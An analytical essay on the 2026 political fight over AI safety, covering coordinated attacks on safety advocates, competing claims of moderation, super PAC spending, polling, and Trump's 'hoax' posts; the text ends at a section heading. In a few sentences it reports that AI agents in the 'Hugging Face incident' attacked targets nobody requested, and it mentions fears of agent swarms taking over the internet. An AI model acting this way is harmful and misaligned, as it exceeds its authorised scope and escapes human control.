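Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, looked directly at attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston is not a neutral observer, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. The analysis appeared on 25 September in Model Republic, whose website links to the Midas Project's social media accounts. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Among these were:

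- calling effective altruism a "doomer cult";
- connecting AI safety to the "woke left";
- criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models;
- arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All nine labels had been in use for some time, but their use rose sharply after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned on 8 September with a widely read warning. Johnston traced many of the busiest accounts to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Some frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

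### Does posting at the same time show coordination?

Johnston concludes that this was a "concerted messaging campaign", but the timing is poor evidence for that. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so people who dislike AI safety would have responded at about the same time whether or not anyone organised them. An observer might initially think an organised campaign is as likely as not, and expect such a surge of responses 95% of the time with a campaign and 90% without one. Seeing the surge should then raise the observer's estimate of a campaign from 50% to only 51%.

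The way Johnston selected accounts is also a problem, because searching for accounts that make an attack will always turn up a group of them. Testing whether insiders drove the backlash would require taking a random sample of all the posts making these attacks and measuring the share from accounts with industry ties. It would also help to know whether posts supporting Coxon surged in the same way, as they presumably did.

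There is stronger evidence of financial ties than of coordination. The ties matter even if nobody gave instructions, because an investor in AI companies has a reason to oppose regulation, and readers may reasonably want to know who the investor is. But people who share interests and read each other's posts can end up repeating the same phrases without planning to.

Similar wording is stronger evidence of coordination than similar timing. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) pointed in January to "suspicious similarities" between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced chips from China. But influencers often copy one another, so copying would have to be ruled out before concluding that the posts were coordinated.

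Better evidence appeared in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers, over more than a year, to link to the same series of articles. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The shared links and the admitted payment make it likely that some attacks on "doomers" were paid for, but they don't make it likely that the September surge was.

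### The charge that safety groups run a campaign of their own

The people Johnston criticises make much the same accusation in return. In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House and Jason Kwon of OpenAI alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) described "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use media pressure and friends in government to become overseers of AI.

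The foundation's summary relies largely on associations, such as some safety researchers' past work on disinformation and METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. It also calls METR's chief executive an advocate of "fringe ideological positions", but its example is open borders. A reader who remembers only the word "fringe" may apply it to the executive's views on AI.

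Kayser-Bril (2026), a critic of the industry, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about future dangers to avoid regulation of what they do now. Other opponents of the warnings think they are a plot to regulate the industry. Both could be right about particular people, but not about everyone who warns about AI.

Safety groups do pay for publicity, as Johnston acknowledges. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into Protect What's Human, a campaign that includes advertisements in key American states. In one advertisement, a mother describes her child's suicide. A public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to speak for the campaign. The institute lists the campaign among the projects on its website, so its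 sponsorship is public, but a viewer may not know whether a particular speaker was paid.

虎嗅网 reports that Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. It also cites the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder, who said in September that a lobbying group had offered her a large sum for a video warning that AI will kill everyone. The group supplied the script but would not name its funder, and Hossenfelder refused. Without a name or a contract, nobody can trace the offer to a safety organisation.

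These amounts don't show which side spends more on messaging, because one is a campaign budget and the other is a price per post. A paid message may still be true, but payment makes it more common than it would otherwise be, so the number of posts is not a reliable measure of how many people agree with it.

### Counting labels and measuring opinion

Researchers can count posts to learn when an attack became common, which accounts repeat it and whom they aim it at. But a count of posts doesn't show how many people are making the attack, because fifty accounts that each call someone a "doomer" 200 times produce as many posts as 10,000 people who each do so once. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to count authors, and even that count covers only people who chose to post.

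Keyword searches for "doomer" also find posts by people who object to the word, quote it or jokingly use it about themselves, so someone has to read a sample to estimate how many posts are attacks. View counts cannot replace a survey, because people also see posts they disagree with.

Still, a small number of accounts could affect what people think others believe, and so start a spiral of silence like the one Noelle-Neumann described. To find out whether "doomer" has this effect, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after a surge like September's, what they think of the danger and how many others they think agree with them, and record which posts they saw.

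## How companies, political groups and commentators present themselves as moderate

Hardly anyone in the AI debate claims to be an extremist. People who call their opponents doomers usually think of themselves as reasonable, and several of the debate's richest participants present themselves as moderate. They mostly do this by naming two extremes, placing themselves in between, presenting a policy as the natural result, and attributing rivals' views to what those rivals stand to gain.

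A speaker who presents a position as moderate may still be right and sincere. But research on the compromise effect suggests that a proposal can gain support merely because it falls between two more extreme ones, so it matters who chose those alternatives.

### Anthropic's "middle way"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the claim to moderation most openly. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He says Anthropic has therefore "sought a middle way" of building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting other companies to compete on safety.

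Amodei had made similar distinctions in January. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his 38-page essay criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often sounded like religion or science fiction. He also criticised the later fashion for talking mainly about opportunity, because he believed real danger was closer than it had been in 2023. Quartz said the essay read as a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. It also described the huge sums at stake in AI as a "trap", an explanation based on interests that applies to Anthropic too.

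The policy in the September essay is "pacing", or slowing the rate at which companies make models more capable. Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
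- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gives two main reasons for the policy. He says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, largely because it now helps to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. Other people can investigate these claims, which support the policy far better than its position between two extremes does.

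Amodei insists that pacing AI development does not mean halting it. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His demands had become stricter within a few months, but he still contrasted them with a halt, which he treated as the extreme.

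Anthropic has an obvious commercial stake in this debate. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to an industry that polices itself. If every company slowed down together, the leader would probably stay ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He answers the suspicion of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has taken the first step alone and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

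People more worried than Amodei have a different complaint. In the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to his January essay, one reader objects that Amodei treats the idea that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one goal as a "hidden assumption". The reader calls it "a carefully argued conclusion". If the reader is right, one of the extremes Amodei contrasts with his own position is partly a caricature, which makes it easier for him to look moderate.

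### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the bill's contents "sensible policies".

Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill would require outside evaluators to check the most advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how hard it would be to block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.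 The bill would override some state AI laws, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's version much weaker. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence, whereas the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators under the draft to compete for customers by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but does not instruct it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

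Hashim grants that Anthropic's draft bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in places, such as companies' security and the risks of automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In the statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino adds that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because ideas such as pacing are too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but he thinks it is a bad sign that Anthropic would start negotiations with such a weak text.

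Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weak, while officials in Washington had been calling companies like it alarmist. Criticism from both sides does not show that a company is moderate, because a muddled or self-serving proposal would attract the same criticism. The two sides also objected to different things. Officials disliked the warnings and the request to slow down, while safety advocates disliked the clauses on auditors and courts.

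### Sam Altman's changing middle

Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position in the company post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. He thought the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems generally smarter than humans, were too great for society to stop its development forever. He also acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious, but promised that OpenAI would act as if they were existential. He proposed releasing gradually more powerful systems so that people had time to adapt, a middle course between giving up the technology and ignoring its dangers.

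Altman has changed the policy he attaches to this description more than the description itself. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, under a president hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In September 2026, according to Karpf, he responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down.

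Altman first asked for licences and later opposed them. Critics can easily explain the change by OpenAI's interests, since the company sells the models that a licensing agency would inspect. A more generous explanation is that he wanted licences only for models above a high threshold, and someone who supports a rule in principle may come to fear how a particular government would apply it. Models also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. But "between stopping and ignoring the risks" described Altman accurately in both positions, so a voter can learn almost nothing from it about which law he would support.

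### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and remained a leading adviser to the president on science and technology. He presents himself as calmer than others in the debate. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong and called the state of the AI race "Goldilocks", because several American companies were competing and none had a monopoly. In September 2026 he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

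Sacks often argues that his rivals' positions serve their own interests. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following July he said that the company "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to the claim that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights were tainted by intellectual property theft, a claim he thought would scare American developers away from them.

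The charge of regulatory capture is plausible in general. If a safety review costs $20 million, a company earning billions will hardly notice, while a start-up earning $50 million might have to close. Companies can answer by asking Congress to exempt small developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare companies that are not building the most advanced systems. That weakens the charge for small start-ups, but less so for a challenger close to building the most advanced systems or the publisher of a powerful open model.

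The leaked bill does not fit the charge very well either. A company trying to shut out rivals should want strict, expensive rules, but Anthropic's draft had cheap audits and made it difficult for the government to stop anyone. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic was more afraid that officials would enforce rules against it than that they would fail to enforce rules against everyone. It had reason to be, since Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. That fear is also self-interested, but it would lead a company to write weak rules, as Anthropic did.

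Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them, to a system in which companies need approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's reply to the companies' talk of pacing. He wrote that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, without asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

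Sacks has a point, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back production. But his reply does not solve the problem the companies describe. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and rivals that agree to slow down risk breaking the law Sacks wants to leave in place. Liability also works best for harm a company can afford to pay for. Someone who expects a catastrophe costing more than the company is worth, or one that leaves nobody to sue, will want checks beforehand.

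Sacks, a wealthy investor in AI, also has a financial interest. If that were enough to dismiss an argument, readers would have to dismiss his as well as Amodei's.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and Dean Ball

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set their view against "both utopian and dystopian visions of the future of AI". By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI over decades, through institutions that can adapt, and can keep control of it without drastic measures. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

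Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, rather than restrict who may build powerful models. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and eventually fail. Their stake is mainly reputational, as they had already published the book *AI Snake Oil* and write a popular newsletter.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replied that people were already adopting AI unusually fast and that superhuman systems would speed up their own adoption. Amodei's report that AI is accelerating AI research makes this criticism stronger than it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that what a model can do in a laboratory differs from what hospitals, courts and factories will let it do. But this answer does not help much if the danger comes from the laboratory, as it did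 in the Hugging Face incident.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish their view from both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, but they don't claim to be halfway between them. In a later guide to their essay, they wrote that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's. Utopians and dystopians both expect superintelligence to arrive and transform everything, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise. A compromise would be a position that nobody has argued for. Their view may be right or wrong, but it is not moderate in the sense of combining parts of both visions.

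Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then returned to think-tank work and commentary, offers a more familiar kind of middle position. In a 2025 paper on private governance, he points out weaknesses in better-known approaches to regulating AI and proposes a "hybrid public-private system". The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

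Critics could object that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, as Bullock fears they would under Anthropic's draft. Ball relies on government oversight to prevent this, since the officials who authorise certifiers can also withdraw permission. His scheme is therefore tougher than Anthropic's draft on who may inspect a company. Lawyers for injured people would still object to the protection from lawsuits, and so should Sacks, who wants liability to discipline the industry. Ball and Sacks are sympathetic to the same administration but propose opposing remedies, and either could call his own the sensible alternative to a heavy-handed regulator.

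### Leading the Future and its opponents in the midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

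The Leading the Future and Public First networks both tried to look moderate. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, its organisers said they wanted sensible guardrails, not total deregulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. This shows that each hoped to find allies in both parties, which is different from holding a position between them. The AI populists also have allies in both parties, but they are not generally called centrists.

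Sataua puts total AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the contests the two networks took part in.

| Contest | Who spent, and on whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
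| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Some accounts attribute $21.3 million of spending on Bores's behalf in New York to supporters of regulation, but according to The Intercept's analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), that figure covers both networks' spending for and against him. His defeat was not a clear vote against regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

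After the general election, Public First announced "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". A poor year for Republicans explains the results in the table at least as well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In the general-election contests above, every Republican facing a Democrat lost, whichever network had supported them, and Ricketts was running against an independent. In Florida, the candidate the industry's network supported beat the one Public First supported. These few contests can't show how much AI contributed.

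Win rates are even less informative, because they include races that a group's candidate was already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, claimed success in about 92% of its races. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but that total combines the two industries, and crypto groups spent far more than AI groups.

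The strongest evidence of hostility to the industry came from ballot measures, in which people voted on the issue directly rather than on candidates or parties. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews had called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". This is good evidence of opposition to data centres, but it reveals little about whether voters want safety tests. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks changed tactics before polling day because of a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's president had supplied a good deal of the AI money in politics, which Altman said in October was clearly not working.

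### One policy against three yardsticks

Whether a self-described moderate is in the middle depends on whose views they are compared with, which could be those of influential people, the public or experts. Mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release is a good example for comparing these views, because nearly everyone in the debate has commented on it.

The table arranges some proposals roughly from least to most restrictive.

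| Proposal or speaker | What would happen to the most powerful models |
|---|---|
| Sacks | No approval process; companies answer to the market and to lawsuits |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national standard |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Checks by evaluators who certify themselves; only a court can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Checks by licensed evaluators |
| Amodei's November principles | Testing and auditing, along with limits on the speed of development |
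| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide halt to development |

By this yardstick, mandatory testing is close to the middle, but the result depends heavily on which positions are listed. Leaving out the halt as unrealistic moves testing towards the strict end, while including everyone who wants a halt and counting the industry as one voice makes testing look lenient. State politics adds more positions. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes how the companies disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) rightly describes a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two sides.

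Verasight found overwhelming support for independent review before release, and the AI Policy Institute found that majorities of both parties favour a formal review of this kind. Support for a law with visible costs would probably be lower, but it could fall a long way and still be a majority. Most people in both parties already want mandatory testing, so for the public it is hardly a compromise between camps.

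A survey by the Institute for Family Studies shows how differently voters and the AI industry's leaders see the centre. Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that the institute surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, combining a national sample with larger samples in six states. Participants read passages by five public figures in random order, without being told who wrote them. The institute opposes federal laws that override state AI rules, but says it worded its questions as neutrally as possible.

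| Author of the passage | What it said | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 | – |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and installs a rich elite | 44 | – |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38 | 18 |
| David Sacks | America must remove red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35 | 21 |
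| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32 | 31 |

Voters split evenly on Andreessen's passage, with more than a third on neither side, though Toscano and Stone suggest that it could plausibly count as a "net disagree" statement. The two passages differ in more than how favourable they are to AI. The Pope is hard to disagree with because he asks builders to be conscientious and proposes no law, whereas Andreessen asks readers to accept a moral duty. So 60% agreement with the Pope's passage and 32% with Andreessen's does not mean that almost twice as many voters support the Pope's policies.

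Altman's position falls somewhere between Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI and Hawley's hostility to it, but more voters agreed with Hawley than with Altman. A candidate who copied Altman's moderate-sounding position would be further from many voters than one who copied Hawley's populist one.

In the same survey, about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 69% supported heavy penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Sacks's preferred remedy, liability, is therefore popular. But he offers it as a reason not to have an approval process, while the public seems to want both. Leading the Future has a harder case to make for its national standard, which would override state laws, because 62% thought state governments should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes.

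Experts are the hardest group to use as a yardstick, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Some 98% agreed that companies developing AGI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. People who specialise in AI governance may well favour it more than other computer scientists do. In a broader 2024 survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, Pew found that 56% were more worried about government regulation not going far enough than about it going too far, compared with 58% of the general public.

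Both surveys suggest that testing itself is uncontroversial among experts, even though experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 30% can both want a model tested before release. But neither survey included a question about a law that forbids releasing a model until it passes a test, and both took place before the rapid progress of 2026.

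By all three measures, someone who asks for mandatory testing has a fair claim to be moderate or mainstream. Most of the argument is over the details, where the claim becomes doubtful. A law can require a test but let the developer choose an undemanding tester, or require a good test but make it nearly impossible to act on the result. Anthropic's draft counts as moderate on whether outsiders should examine models, but has a much weaker claim on whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous one, a power that four in five of Verasight's respondents supported.

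### The argument to moderation

Philosophers use the term "argument to moderation" for the mistake of concluding that a view is true, or more likely to be true, because it lies between two others. Even if a policy really does lie in the middle, that is no reason to believe the forecast behind it.

If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 21%, a listener might settle on the midpoint, 11%. If a third person then says 81%, the midpoint of the range rises to 41%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Anyone who wants the listener to worry more can bring in a speaker with a higher estimate, and anyone who wants the listener to worry less can bring in someone who says the chance is zero.

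If many people estimate something independently and their errors are random, the average is often better than most of the individual estimates because the errors partly cancel out. This doesn't support taking the midpoint between two extremes that a speaker has picked, especially when most of the people in the debate read and react to one another.

The extremes that make a position look moderate can also shift as the technology changes. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that the "fast" progress opponents of pacing want is modest compared with what self-improving AI might reach. He thinks most supporters of pacing want progress at least as fast as their opponents do, and want to avoid something far faster. He quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket that would take a car from 65 to 10,000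 miles per hour. Pacing looks fast compared with a halt, but it looks cautious compared with the acceleration Eth describes, as almost any policy would.

The word "pacing" has also come to mean different things. Amodei uses it for something short of halting progress. In a letter discussed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the government only to help develop the tools for pacing, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, uses the word to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built, and recommends pacing mainly to reduce existential risk. A politician could endorse "pacing the frontier" and later support any of these positions or none of them.

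### When a compromise is worth having

Defenders of the middle can reasonably argue that people who must live under the same law need a policy before they agree about the future of AI. A compromise that enough of them can accept can be valuable as policy even if the middle forecast is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe would cost 100 units, testing costs 2 and halves the chance of it, and a halt costs 30 and removes the chance entirely. A sceptic thinks the chance is 2% and a worrier thinks it is 40%. The table shows the net benefit each would expect from testing and from a halt, compared with doing nothing.

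| | Testing | A halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (2% chance) | −1 | −28 |
| Worrier (40% chance) | +18 | +10 |

For the sceptic, testing costs 2 and avoids an expected loss of 1, so it is slightly wasteful. For the worrier, it avoids an expected loss of 20 at the same cost. The sceptic could accept testing in exchange for a small concession, such as one national law in place of many different state laws. Neither has to change their estimate or pretend that the true chance is 21%. With these numbers, even the worrier prefers testing to a halt. If the catastrophe were deadlier or the test less effective, the worrier would prefer the halt, and agreement would be harder to reach.

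The bargain works only if testing halves the danger. If developers can choose lenient evaluators, testing might cost 2 and achieve nothing, leaving the worrier worse off for having given up the state laws. Safety advocates feared roughly this from Anthropic's draft, so their anger was consistent with a willingness to compromise.

Uncertainty is also a reason to make a compromise easy to revise, since one side's forecast will turn out to be closer to the truth. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". Otherwise, Congress would have to pass another law each time the technology changed, and both sides would have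 to renegotiate the compromise.

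## September 2026: warnings from inside the companies meet a presidential campaign

In September 2026 President Trump publicly rejected the warnings about AI. Americans were not randomly assigned to hear him, so the month is a much weaker test of party cues than an experiment would be, but it involved a real leader, real warnings and a national audience.

### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and posted his widely read warning. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay asking for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman backed him that weekend, writing that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also names Elon Musk among the executives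 asking for more government oversight. It reports that on 14 September Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

None of these people was a Democratic politician. Altman had reportedly met Trump days earlier, at the Republicans' midterm convention in Dallas. On Zaller's account, an ordinary Republican who came across the warnings that week had little partisan reason to resist them. Some had already heard a rebuttal, though. David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and with competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

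Trump answered on 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

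In Entman's terms, the posts are an unusually complete frame. They define the problem as a conspiracy, condemn the people behind it and offer the president as the remedy. They also contain a party cue. Basu reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. A supporter who had never thought about AI could tell from that list which side to take. The posts go well beyond calling a view fringe, so if party cues matter, they should have affected Republicans much more than anyone else.

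Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This doesn't fit well with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out competitors, because the same rules can't both bankrupt the company and give it the market. But the two accusations work equally well as reasons to distrust the people giving the warning, and few listeners would have compared them.

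### The campaign against effective altruism

Officials also attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said in a television interview that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). By 17 September, Gold (2026) was calling the posts a "meme campaign" in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

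The connection the officials drew between effective altruism and the AI companies has some basis. Scribner notes that Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of the movement's members leaned left, so a Republican might well see them as belonging to the other side. None of this is evidence about whether AI systems can escape control, and Amodei had based his warning partly on a cyberattack that AI agents had already carried out.

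The slogan's weakness as a party cue is that many people have probably never heard of effective altruism. From the contrast with "Americanism", they can tell that they are meant to oppose it, but not that it is associated with Democrats. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" comes closer to naming a party, because he says the network includes former Biden officials.

The individuals under attack were not well known either. In early October, Navigator Research found that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. Those with an opinion were mostly negative, by 12% to 6% for Amodei and 22% to 13% for Altman. Discrediting them can't have much effect on people who don't know who they are. For most people, the best-known participant in the September argument was Trump.

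### The accord and the new name

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies and ordered the federal government to call AI "Super Intelligence". He argued at a summit with the companies that they should "self-regulate", according to Navigator Research. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

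The accord presents AI risk as something that responsible companies and a capable president can manage without a new law. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk is a hoax, although Trump could reply that the auditors are there to prevent hacking and fraud, not a robot takeover. Supporters who took their opinions from him could now believe either that the danger was imaginary or that the president had dealt with it, and either belief would be a reason to worry less.

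The new name resembles what framing researchers call an equivalent wording. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the same software now has a grander name. But people who fear that AI could cause human extinction already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than humans, which many of them want to delay or prevent. If the government uses the word for every chatbot and scanning program, a demand to halt superintelligence starts to sound like a demand to ban them all. The change could also backfire by making ordinary software sound alarming.

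Neither effect is likely to have been large by early October, when 59% of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about the order. But pollsters who adopt the new term in questions they have asked for years won't be able to tell a change in opinion from a reaction to the word.

### Six polls in five weeks

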